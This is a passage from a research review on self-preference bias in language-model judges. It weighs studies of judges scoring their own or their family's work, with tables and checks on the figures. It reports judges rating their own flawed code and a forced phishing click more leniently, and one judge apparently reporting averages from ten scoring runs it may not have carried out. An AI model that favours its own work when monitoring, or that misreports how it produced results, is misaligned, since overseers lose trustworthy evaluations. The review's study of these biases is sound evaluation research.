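Each judge is compared with the average of the other two, so each column adds up to zero apart from rounding. Qwen's −2.78 is balanced by the other two judges' +1.26 and +1.52 for the same comments. The Gemma and Llama judges marked each other's families down heavily, which may have led them to choose Qwen's comments more often in pairwise comparisons. A neutral Qwen judge would then look harsh on its own family. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and the disagreements between Gemma and Llama are larger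 than Qwen's apparent harshness.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found no family effect. Three models answered the same 45 health questions in each of three Indian languages, so the researchers could measure how far a judge rated one model's answer above or below the judge's average for that question. From this they subtracted the same figure for human raters, and then the average result for judges from other families.

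The differences were +0.028 standard deviations for sarvam-m (a model suited to Indian languages), −0.035 for Qwen 3 and −0.008 for Llama. In each case, randomly reassigning the judges produced a difference at least that large more than half the time.

The human ratings don't affect these results, because they are subtracted from every judge's scores and cancel out when one group of judges is compared with another. The judges' scores also had an average correlation of only 0.093 with the human scores on this benchmark. This is weak evidence of neutrality, since judges that track quality so poorly may behave differently on tasks they can judge well.

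### Whether the negative results repeat

The table lists the main blind results. A plus sign means a judge favours its own family, and a minus sign means it is harsher on it. "Points" are percentage points, and a ratio of 1 means no bias.

| Study | Judge | Comparison | Sign | Size | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Play Favorites* | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Own answers and relatives' answers | + | Around 0.02 for own answers | Human ratings, judge severity, length |
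| *Play Favorites* | Llama 3 8B | Own answers | − | Significant at the 10% level, largest for faithfulness | Same |
| *Play Favorites* | Llama 3, Mistral | Relatives' answers | None | No clear effect | Same |
| Awuni and colleagues | Gemma 2, Yi 1.5, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 | Own family's answers | + | 8.4, 7.6, 7.6 and 3.4 points | Other judges, both orders, human verdicts |
| Pombal and colleagues | GPT-5 | Own failures, code and medical | + | Ratios of 20.15 and 1.54 | Unrelated models, tests for code, vote for medical |
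| Pombal and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | Own failures, code and medical | + and − | 1.34 and 0.71 | Same |
| Pombal and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | Own failures, code and medical | + and − | 1.17 and 0.80 | Same |
| Pombal and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Own failures, code and medical | + and − | 1.71 and 0.90 | Same |
| Stahl and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B | Own family's comments | + | 3.80 and 2.63 points | Other judges, both orders |
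| Stahl and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | Own family's comments | − | 2.78 points | Same |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Sarvam, Qwen, Llama | Own family's answers | None | +0.028, −0.035 and −0.008 standard deviations | Same question, other judges |

Two studies used Qwen 2.5 72B as a judge, so it provides the most direct check. In one study it was 7.6 points more favourable to its own family than the other judges, and in the other it was 2.78 points less favourable. The tasks differed, so the results could both be right, but they don't support a general tendency towards harshness. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 favoured their own families in both studies.

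Llama comes closest to a pattern of marking its own family down. It had the smallest family preference of the four families in Awuni and colleagues' panel, and its judges had the two lowest ratios on HealthBench. Llama 3 8B also marked itself down in *Play Favorites*. These results are consistent with Llama judges favouring themselves less than most judges do, and being harsh on some tasks. However, the results span three generations of models, and the Llama 4 judges were clearly lenient with their own code.

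Noise could explain some of the remaining negatives, since none of these five studies used Roytburg and colleagues' substitution test. Neither the near-zero average in Chae and colleagues' blind experiment nor the below-consensus scores from Visa Research settles the question.

There is least evidence about judges from the companies that make the best-known chatbots. Only *Play Favorites* and Pombal and colleagues had GPT or Claude judges grade work from their own families, and most of the clear effects favoured the judge's own family. Neither tested for harshness in the way proposed earlier, by comparing how often a judge rejects its own correct work with how often it rejects other models' correct work.

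## What does the study that reported self-critical judges show?

The most direct claim that leading chatbots mark themselves down comes from Wang and colleagues at Visa Research. They describe their results as the first quantitative evidence of negative self-evaluation bias in frontier (the most capable) models. *Play Favorites* had already found that a small model, Llama 3 8B, scored its own answers too low. In the Visa study, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet both scored their own work lower than their peers did. They probably weren't being harder on themselves to compensate for possible bias, because both were also strict with most other work, and neither gave itself a lower score when the prompt named the model that wrote each piece.

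### Five models write, then judge

Payment networks give every merchant a category code, such as 5411 for grocery stores, and some categories carry more risk of fraud and disputed payments than others. Wang and colleagues asked five models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, Perplexity Sonar, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to describe five levels of merchant risk, from very low to very high. For each level, each model wrote a short rationale covering topics such as regulation, fraud and refunds, and picked three typical merchant categories. The models worked from a public list of category names and had no transaction data.

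The same five models then scored all five sets of rationales, including their own. The final score was the average of five marks out of 10, for accuracy, quality, consistency, completeness and practical use. The prompt identified each author by model name in the named condition and as "Expert 1" to "Expert 5" in the anonymised condition, where each number always stood for the same model. Twenty-six specialists from a payment network also scored the rationales on the same criteria, knowing the authors only as "LLM1" to "LLM5".

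The researchers compared each judge's score for its own work with the average score from the other four judges:

| Judge | Own score, named | Own score, anonymised | Deviation from peers, named | Deviation from peers, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 8.72 | −0.33 | −0.30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | 9.08 | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 9.16 | +0.77 | +0.56 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 9.12 | +0.71 | +0.60 |
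| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.40 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

### Strict with themselves or strict with everyone?

In the named condition, Claude scored GPT-5.1's work 0.33 points below the other judges' average, a slightly larger gap than for its own work. GPT-5.1 scored Claude's work 0.39 points below the other judges' average. Both judges gave GPT-5.1's work 8.80, and they nearly agreed on Claude's work, which got 9.02 from GPT-5.1 and 9.08 from Claude. If each judge were especially hard on itself, it should have scored its own work lower than the other strict judge did, but neither did.

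The difference of differences described earlier makes the same check across all the works. These are the results from the final scores in the paper's appendix, with the differences calculated before rounding:

| Judge | Own work, named | Average for others' work, named | Difference, named | Difference, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
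| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.14 | +0.63 | +0.76 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.14 | +0.57 | +0.34 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | −0.06 | +0.27 | +0.34 |

When judges can see the names, general strictness accounts for about two thirds of GPT-5.1's apparent harshness towards itself and nearly all of Claude's. Gemini and Grok still favour themselves by more than half a point.

However, some of the published final scores don't equal the average of the five marks beside them, as they should. GPT-5.1's marks for Claude average 9.22, but the final score is printed as 9.02. Claude's marks for GPT-5.1 average 9.00, but the final score is 8.80. Sonar's marks for Gemini average 8.18, but the final score is 8.58. The errors could be in the final scores or in the individual marks, and readers can't tell which from the paper.

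Two of these discrepancies affect the comparison between the two strict judges. If the individual marks are right, GPT-5.1 gave itself 0.20 less than Claude gave it, and Claude gave itself 0.14 less than GPT-5.1 gave it. The differences in the named condition then become −0.24 for GPT-5.1 and −0.17 for Claude, compared with −0.22 and −0.17 without names.

Gemini's and Grok's generous marks for themselves also raise the consensus on their work, so a fairer calculation leaves each author out of the consensus on its own work. With the recalculated totals, GPT-5.1's difference is −0.33 when the prompt named the authors and −0.29 when it hid them, and Claude's is −0.25 and −0.24. Both judges may therefore have scored their own work somewhat more harshly than other work. But if they were reacting to their own names, we would expect the difference to shrink when the names were hidden, and it stayed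 about the same.

Judges avoiding both ends of the scale could explain part of this gap. Such judges would tend to give the best work lower scores, and the human experts ranked Claude's rationales first and GPT-5.1's second. GPT-5.1 does seem to have scored this way. In the anonymised condition, it scored Claude's work about 0.4 points lower than the other judges did, and Sonar's, which the experts ranked last, about 0.3 points higher. The scores Claude gave fit this pattern only weakly.

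*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) avoids this difficulty by having judges compare answers of equal quality. Wang and colleagues couldn't do that because they had only one set of rationales from each model. As a result, we can't tell from their data whether a judge treated its own work differently because it was its own or because it was very good.

### What the human experts gave the same work

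A judge that scores its own work lower than the other models do isn't necessarily too strict, because the other models may be too generous. When the authors were named, the five judges scored the rationales an average of 0.46 points higher than the human experts did. GPT-5.1 gave its own work 8.80, and the experts gave it 8.81. Claude gave its own work 9.08, and the experts gave it 8.88. Compared with the experts, neither judge was clearly too hard on itself. Gemini and Grok scored their own work 1.14 and 1.03 points higher than the experts did.

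The experts' scores varied, with standard deviations of 0.67 for GPT-5.1's work and 0.76 for Claude's. With 26 experts, their average has a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 points, so a small bias in either direction could go undetected.

GPT-5.1's result also looks less neutral alongside its scores for other models. It scored their work an average of 0.34 points above the human experts' scores, but did not raise its own work in the same way. Claude treated its own work and other models' work almost equally, scoring them 0.20 and 0.25 points above the experts' scores. Much of GPT-5.1's higher average came from Sonar, whose work it scored 0.69 points above the experts' scores. It scored Claude's work only 0.14 points above, which again suggests a compressed scale.

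The researchers also compared the models' risk rankings with four years of payment data. Claude's rankings had the highest correlation with actual risk, at 0.77, while GPT-5.1's came fourth of the five, at 0.56. These correlations are evidence of how well the models assess risk, but they don't show whether the models judged fairly, since the payment data contain no correct score for a rationale.

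### What changed when the judges saw the names

GPT-5.1 and Claude did not score their own work lower when the prompt named them, although compensatory rigour predicts that they would. GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.08 points higher with names than without, and Claude gave its own work 9.08 in both conditions, 0.20 points above the human average.

Claude's deviation from its peers still went from −0.16 to −0.31 because the other judges' average mark for its work rose from 9.24 to 9.40 when they saw its name. The other judges' average for GPT-5.1 rose from 9.02 to 9.14, slightly more than the mark GPT-5.1 gave itself.

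| Judge | Change for GPT-5.1's work when named | Change for Claude's work when named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.20 | +0.38 |
| Grok 4 | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.56 | +0.42 |

Claude may still be showing a weaker form of compensatory rigour, by withholding a bonus that the other judges give for Claude's reputation. Its change in marks was about 0.16 lower than the other judges' average change. But that average is a poor estimate of what a neutral judge would have done, because the other judges reacted so differently. Gemini and Sonar raised their marks for both works, while Grok lowered its marks for both.

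The two judges' scores for other models also count against this explanation. When the names appeared, Claude lowered its scores for the other four works by an average of about 0.2 points and left the score for its own work unchanged. GPT-5.1 lowered the others by about 0.1 and raised its own slightly. The average reductions are smaller with the recalculated totals, but seeing the names still shifted both judges' scores slightly in favour of their own work, whereas a judge trying not to look partial would be expected to shift the other way.

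The labels limit the test. "Expert 4" hides the author but also suggests a qualified person, so replacing it with "Claude 4.5 Sonnet" may remove some prestige as well as reveal the source. The study didn't use false names, so it couldn't test how a judge scores the same text when the prompt credits it to a competitor. The published prompt describes the judge as an expert in payments risk but doesn't identify which of the five listed models it is. As Lehr and colleagues found with GPT-4o, a model can lack a preference for its own name because nothing in the prompt links that name to itself.

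### How the researchers interpret the result

Wang and colleagues call the two judges' behaviour "self-critical", but they don't claim that the judges single out their own companies' work for harsh scores. They note that Claude marked GPT-5.1 down by a similar amount, and suggest that each judge applies its own general standard to all the work it scores. They argue that names can't be the main cause because no judge's deviation changed direction when the work was anonymised, although the deviations shrank by an average of 25.8%. Based on the human scores, they describe GPT-5.1 and Claude as realistic rather than unduly harsh.

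Much of this interpretation is reasonable, and it supports judge severity more than compensatory rigour. The researchers acknowledge that the judges might have recognised their own style without seeing a name, and propose testing this with rewritten or artificial rationales. They also suggest that training in self-critique or on human feedback might have produced the stricter standards, but their experiment tests neither explanation.

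The researchers' comparison with human psychology is less convincing. They suggest that strong models underrate themselves, as in imposter syndrome, and that weak ones overrate themselves, as in the Dunning–Kruger effect. But Sonar, which both the experts and the other models ranked last, overrated itself much less than Gemini or Grok did. Five models are also too few to establish such a pattern.

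### Whether the ten runs were independent

The paper reports each score as an average of ten "Monte Carlo" runs, meaning repeated scorings that vary because the model's output is partly random. Its description of the algorithm seems to describe ten separate requests for each judge and each piece of work, but the published prompt tells the judge to perform ten independent scoring runs itself, calculate the averages and standard deviations, and report the results in a series of six messages. The prompt also tells the judge to use a temperature of 0.7, a randomness setting that a model can't change by following an instruction in its prompt.

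If the researchers used the prompt as published, the judges may have made up a plausible average and spread without scoring anything ten times. Some of the numbers are hard to explain otherwise. The completeness mark comes from counting how many of 25 required points a work covers, so it can change only in steps of 0.4. GPT-5.1 reported an average of 9.8 for Claude's completeness with a standard deviation of 0.07, but ten marks that followed this rule and averaged 9.8 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.2. So GPT-5.1 either didn't follow the counting rule or reported a spread that didn't come from ten actual marks. It would also be surprising if a program had calculated the totals that don't match their individual marks.

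Even if a judge wrote out all ten scores, they wouldn't be independent, because each new score would depend partly on those already in the conversation. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked eleven models to generate 1,000 random numbers in a single response. The median model passed a statistical test for only 7% of the distributions it had to imitate. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models can't reliably sample even from simple distributions without tools or a worked-out procedure for generating random numbers.

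Separate requests did even worse at matching the required distributions in Zhao and colleagues' tests. But a judge's scores don't have to match a known distribution. Repeating the judgement is meant to show how much the judge's own scores vary, which requires separate runs. Unless we know the runs were separate, we can't use the reported standard deviations to tell whether a change such as GPT-5.1's 0.08 is more than noise.

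### One task and older models

Even ten properly separate runs would have covered only one set of rationales per model, on one specialised subject. Another set from the same model might have been better or worse, and the judges might have scored it differently. In clinical reasoning, *CLExEval* (2026) also subtracted peer scores from self-scores and found the opposite sign for both models it examined. With self-scores of about 0.9, GPT-4o-mini rated itself 0.051 above its peers' average, and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B rated itself 0.096 above. This doesn't contradict the Visa result, because the models are different and the subtraction has the same weakness when it doesn't account for judges' severity. It does show that model judges don't always score themselves lower than their peers do.

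The result may not carry over to newer versions of the same models either. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, score 977 Portuguese student essays, with three runs per essay. The judges' severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Repeating the runs made the scores more stable but not as accurate as a second trained human's. All five version changes in the study, including the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, shifted severity by more than chance would explain, the largest by 133 points. Updating one judge could therefore change which models in a panel appear self-critical, even if none of them treats its own work differently from other models' work.

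## What happens when a judge is told that the work is its own?

Most judges give work a higher score when the prompt says that it is their own. In 2026, Chae and colleagues at KAIST tested ten models, and all ten scored work labelled as their own above work labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false. The labels didn't name a company, so the reputation of GPT or Claude couldn't affect the result. This makes the study a direct test of whether judges are harsher on work they are told is their own, and the results mostly go against compensatory rigour.

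### Grading choices instead of prose

The effect of an author label is hard to study on ordinary text, because a judge may guess from the style who wrote it, or that the label is false. Chae and colleagues avoided this by having judges grade selections from a shared list. The list had 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style, and each model picked the 20 most useful. No selection contained its author's own wording, because every model chose from the same sentences.

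The selections still gave some indication of which model had made them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent. Any two of its selections shared roughly 11 of their 20 items, compared with about 2 for random picking. A judge could in principle have recognised its own selections by the items chosen, but not by their phrasing.

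The judges scored each selection from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the items depend on each other) and "tellability" (whether the story would be worth telling). These scores have no correct values, and the researchers didn't check them against human ratings. The study can therefore show that a label changed a score, but not whether the score became more accurate.

### Scores without labels

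In the blind experiment, some judges scored their own selections higher than other models' selections, and others scored their own lower. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher on average, while the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. Much of this reflected differences in quality; for example, nearly every judge ranked Kimi's selections among the best. With the controls for quality and severity described earlier, and without the two judges that barely used the scale, the average effect of judging one's own work was +0.003 points.

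Originality was the one criterion on which judges seemed to mark down their own selections, by 0.133 points. This needn't be modesty, because the lowest mark on that criterion is for selections that lean on familiar story patterns, and a model's own favourite ingredients may well look familiar to it. The effect was also no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them (estimate −0.144, 95% confidence interval −0.41 to +0.12).

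In that second analysis, the average own-work effect on the overall score was +0.18, with a standard deviation between judges of 0.41. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one judge in three would score its own selections lower than the analysis's controls for quality and severity predict. Some judges may therefore be harder on their own selections in blind grading. But compensatory rigour should increase when a judge knows the work is its own, and here it decreased.

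### The same selection under two labels

For the labelled experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored almost identically when blind. The blind scores in a pair differed by at most 0.25 points overall and 1 point on each criterion. Each judge had 40 pairs and saw one selection at a time. It scored each selection three times under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The experiment produced 4,800 sets of marks.

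Labeling selections as the judge's own raised their scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the other label. Whether the label was true made almost no difference. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the judge had made them and 4.91 when it hadn't. Under the other label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48.

The table's first column of numbers gives each judge's raw gap from the blind experiment. The next two show how far each label moved the judge's scores from its blind scores for the same selections. The last column gives the label effect, which is the difference between those two shifts.

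| Judge | Own minus others', blind | Under "your own selection" | Under "another language model" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.147 | −0.386 | +0.533 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.019 | −0.340 | +0.321 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.443 | +0.101 | +0.342 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.275 | −0.023 | +0.298 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.175 | −0.444 | +0.619 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.302 | −0.339 | +0.641 |
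| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.192 | −0.384 | +0.192 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.081 | −0.265 | +0.346 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.126 | −0.195 | +0.321 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.131 | −0.523 | +0.654 |

If the judges showed compensatory rigour, the last column would contain negative numbers, but all ten are positive. If labels had no effect and the sign of each judge's number were a coin toss, that would happen about once in a thousand experiments. The smaller Qwen model, which seemed to be the harshest on its own work in the blind experiment, had the largest label effect in its own favour.

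Llama 4 Maverick's scores fell by 0.192 points from the blind baseline when the prompt called a selection its own, and by twice as much when the prompt attributed it to another author. Maverick was stricter whenever the prompt mentioned an author, but less so when that author was itself. An experiment with only the first label and a blind baseline would have misleadingly made Maverick look self-critical.

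GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are newer models from the same families as the two judges that looked self-critical in the Visa study. Both scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's, while Claude only raised its scores for work labelled as its own.

Averaged over the ten judges, about two thirds of the label effect came from lower scores under "another language model" and one third from higher scores under "your own selection". This split is less certain than the total. Judges given the blind prompt were told only that the items came from a larger pool, while judges given either label also learned that a language model had chosen them. A judge with a low opinion of machine-made stories might then give a lower score, whichever model made the selection. Because this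 would happen under both labels, it should largely cancel out of the label effect, but it could make the penalty for another model's selection look larger and the bonus for the judge's own look smaller.

### Research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment on a task closer to ordinary grading. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals on three topics, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges then scored 85 matched pairs on five scales from 1 to 10.

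| Scale | Effect of the own label | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 | below 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | below 0.001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 | 0.202 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | 0.016 |

The overall effect has the same sign as before but is less than a third as large relative to the length of the scale. Feasibility is the exception, where judges were slightly harsher on work labeled as their own, rating a proposal as less practical when the prompt said it was theirs. The evidence for this exception is only moderate because five scales were tested.

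The lower feasibility score may not mean that the judge is generally harsher on its own work. Novel projects are often harder to carry out, so a judge that sees a proposal as bolder might rate it higher on novelty and lower on feasibility. A judge trying to avoid the appearance of favouritism would more plausibly have held down the overall score, but that score went up.

### An older experiment with swapped labels

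*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) had already used label swapping to investigate whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could pick out its own news summaries from those of two other models and human writers 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 examples were enough to bring accuracy above 90%. Across the trained models, the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This trend, like the similar one in Pombal and colleagues' data, counts against compensatory rigour.

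In a separate test, they showed each judge two summaries of the same article and labeled them by source, with the labels either correct or swapped. The figures below give the judge's average preference for the summary it had actually written, where 0.5 is neutral. XSUM and CNN/DailyMail are collections of news articles.

| Judge | XSUM: no labels | XSUM: correct | XSUM: swapped | CNN: no labels | CNN: correct | CNN: swapped |
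|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 followed the labels. Its preference for the summary marked as its own was 0.73 when the label was true and 0.68 (1 minus 0.32) when it was false. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern more weakly. On CNN/DailyMail the labels hardly mattered. GPT-4 kept preferring its own text whether the labels were true or false, so a label doesn't always override the content.

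Adding labels moved Llama 2 from neutral to very strongly preferring its own summaries, but swapping the labels changed nothing, so it can't have been responding to which summary carried its name. Its results therefore provide no evidence about the effect of self-labels.

Each label in this experiment was a source followed by "'s summary", so the labels probably named the models. If they did, the models' reputations could account for part of GPT-4's reversal.

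### When the conversation implies authorship

A prompt can also suggest authorship without stating it. In a chat, anything in one of the model's earlier replies looks like the model's own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared this with a plain statement of authorship. They gave models software problems to fix and asked them to rate the resulting code from 0 to 10. Sometimes the code appeared in the user's message, and sometimes in an earlier reply by the model. In another version, the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

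Implying that the judge had written the code made the ratings more generous, mainly for code that was wrong. Tests showed which fixes worked, providing a check on how well the ratings separated good code from bad. When GPT-5 rated its own code presented in a user's message, it rated a working fix above a broken one in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when the code appeared in an earlier reply, and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

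The extra generosity in these coding tasks mostly required both the conversation layout and code that the judge had really written. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same layout, as though Claude had written it, the figure stayed at 99%. In the story selections, by contrast, a false label had as much effect as a true one, perhaps because those selections had no style that could have shown that the label was false.

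Telling the judge outright who wrote the work had much less effect. For a set of insecure code changes, the researchers told the judge that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or didn't say who had. The average risk ratings typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other. The researchers conclude that explicit statements of authorship don't reliably produce the bias.

This result is closer to that of Chae and colleagues than the descriptions suggest. An effect of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the effect on research proposals was only about 0.2, which would fall well within the 0.5 points that Khullar and colleagues treat as negligible. Explicit labels may have a small effect that only one of the studies was designed to detect.

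An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a similar effect outside coding. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Related experiments suggest that models are generous partly because they check their own replies less carefully for errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted the same errors either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. Models often corrected the error only when it was in the user's message, and this "blind spot" was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding "Wait" after the error led to many more corrections, so the models could evidently find the mistakes when prompted to check.

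How much this matters for a full review is less clear. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs and had a model review them either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6% and reviews in the original one scored 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new conversation, but it came from one of the runs. Only a second review in the same conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

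### Where models do lean against themselves

A result in Khullar and colleagues' appendix suggests that models judge work more harshly when told it is their own. Models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, which were either presented neutrally or attributed to the model doing the rating. Of the ten models ranked, seven rated essays more harshly when the essays were supposedly their own, and three rated them more leniently. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

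This ranking would be the strongest evidence for compensatory rigour in any of the studies of implied or anonymous authorship, but it conflicts with the paper's main text, which reports that lenient shifts were more common than harsh ones on essays. Harsher ratings are plausible, because a model trained to avoid harmful content might well condemn a harmful essay more severely when the essay appears to be its own. But the paper may have mixed up the signs in the ranking. Elsewhere it subtracts the neutral harmfulness rating from the self-attributed one, so a negative number means leniency. If the ranking lists those raw numbers, its harsh and lenient ends are reversed, seven of the ten models were lenient, and the ranking agrees with the main text. Until someone checks the data, the ranking is weak evidence for either harshness or leniency.

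Clearer evidence comes from debates, in which models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates between copies of the same model. When two copies disagreed, the researchers recorded how often a model switched to the other copy's answer (its conformity) and how often it kept its own (its obstinacy). They then removed the labels that marked one answer as the model's own and the other as a peer's. Their measure of bias is

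(conformity − obstinacy with labels) − (conformity − obstinacy without labels).

With labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer on 80.0% of disputed medical questions and kept its own on 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the gap was 0.024. The bias is the difference between the two gaps, 0.584, and a positive value means that the labels pushed the model towards its peer. Across five small open-weight models and four sets of questions, the bias was positive in 18 of 20 results.

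So a label can make a model give less weight to its own work, and this caution isn't always justified. Without the labels, Qwen abandoned correct answers to those medical questions 64.3% less often, but corrected wrong ones only 14.9% less often.

However, giving way in a debate is different from grading one piece of work at a time, where nobody contradicts the judge. Chatbots tend to give too much weight to anyone who contradicts them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using questions about the latitude of cities. When advice from another model contradicted its answer, Gemma 3 12B lost about 2.6 times as much confidence as the stated reliability of the advice justified.

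In the same experiment, Gemma also kept its original answer more often when it could see it, changing its mind 13.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% when the researchers hid the answer. The researchers attribute this to a drive for consistency with earlier commitments. Simple copying doesn't explain it, because on very easy questions Gemma usually changed a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own. The same drive may also help explain the results with story selections, because the prompt told the judge that it had earlier chosen those items as the most useful, and a low score would have contradicted that choice.

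### What remains of compensatory rigour

These results rule out a general habit of marking down anything that the prompt calls the judge's own, at least for the ten models and the kinds of work in Chae and colleagues' study. Compensatory rigour could still exist if training discourages models from promoting their developer, and the word "your" may not trigger it because nobody's commercial interest is at stake. Anonymous labels can't test this possibility. The experiments also didn't tell any judge that the work came from a different model by the same developer, so they don't directly measure harshness towards a model family.

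Another possible defence is that judges do restrain themselves and would otherwise have favoured their own work even more. Testing this would require scores from the same model before and after the training that supposedly taught it restraint. Without that comparison, the claim would fit the results whether the label raised scores or lowered them, so the scores in these studies can't support it.

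## What happens when the label names the judge's own company or model?

When a label names a real company, judges mostly respond to that company's reputation, and some also slightly favour their own company. In a few results, however, Gemini and Qwen judges rate work less favourably under their own family's name than under some rivals' names. To tell whether they are being stricter to compensate for a possible bias towards their own family, we need to know how other judges react to the same name.

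### Two judges that voted for themselves less often

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten short blog posts, one for each of the same ten titles. The same models then voted for the best of the three posts on each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false ones. In the first false set, ChatGPT's posts carried Gemini's name, Gemini's carried Claude's, and Claude's carried ChatGPT's. The second set rotated the names the other way.

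The table shows how often each judge voted for its own posts. For Gemini, the last two columns are the same because its true label is "Gemini".

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Own posts labelled "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 44.66% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.32% | 11.32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60% | 18.48% |

Two of the three judges voted for themselves less often once they saw the true names, as compensatory rigour predicts. Gemini's share of votes for itself fell by 34 points, and the researchers call it the most self-critical of the three.

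But the other two judges also voted for Gemini's posts less often when the posts were labelled with Gemini's name. ChatGPT's votes for them fell from about 7% to 1.34%, and Claude's fell from about 12% to zero. Subtracting the average of these drops, about 9 points, from Gemini's own drop leaves an extra self-penalty of 25 points. This difference of differences is misleading, because a judge that starts at 7% can't drop by more than 7 points (a floor effect).

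Odds are less affected by the floor. The odds are the share of votes a post gets divided by the share it doesn't get. Gemini's odds of choosing its own post fell from 0.83 to 0.13, a factor of about 6.5. ChatGPT's odds of choosing Gemini's post fell from 0.075 to 0.014, a factor of about 5.5, and Claude's fell to zero. By this measure, Gemini's votes for posts under its own name fell about as much as its rivals' votes did.

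The false labels provide another check because they put Gemini's name on posts that the other judges liked. When their own posts carried Gemini's name, ChatGPT's votes for them fell by 24.2 points and Claude's by 28.2. Gemini's drop was larger, at 34 points, so it may have penalised itself a little more. However, ChatGPT's and Claude's posts faced weaker competition, since one of the two competing posts was Gemini's, which those judges rarely chose even without labels.

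Gemini also gave its own posts 51.35% of its votes when they carried Claude's name. The 40-point gap between that share and the share it gave them under true labels is consistent with compensatory rigour, but also with a judge that rates Claude highly and Gemini poorly.

ChatGPT's smaller drop probably has a similar cause. Votes for the best post must add up to 100%, and ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts rose by 11 percentage points when it saw Claude's name. About half of that increase came from votes for ChatGPT's own posts and half from votes for Gemini's. Claude's votes for its own posts rose by 13.3 points, only slightly more than ChatGPT's votes for them did, so much of Claude's apparent self-preference may also be due to its reputation.

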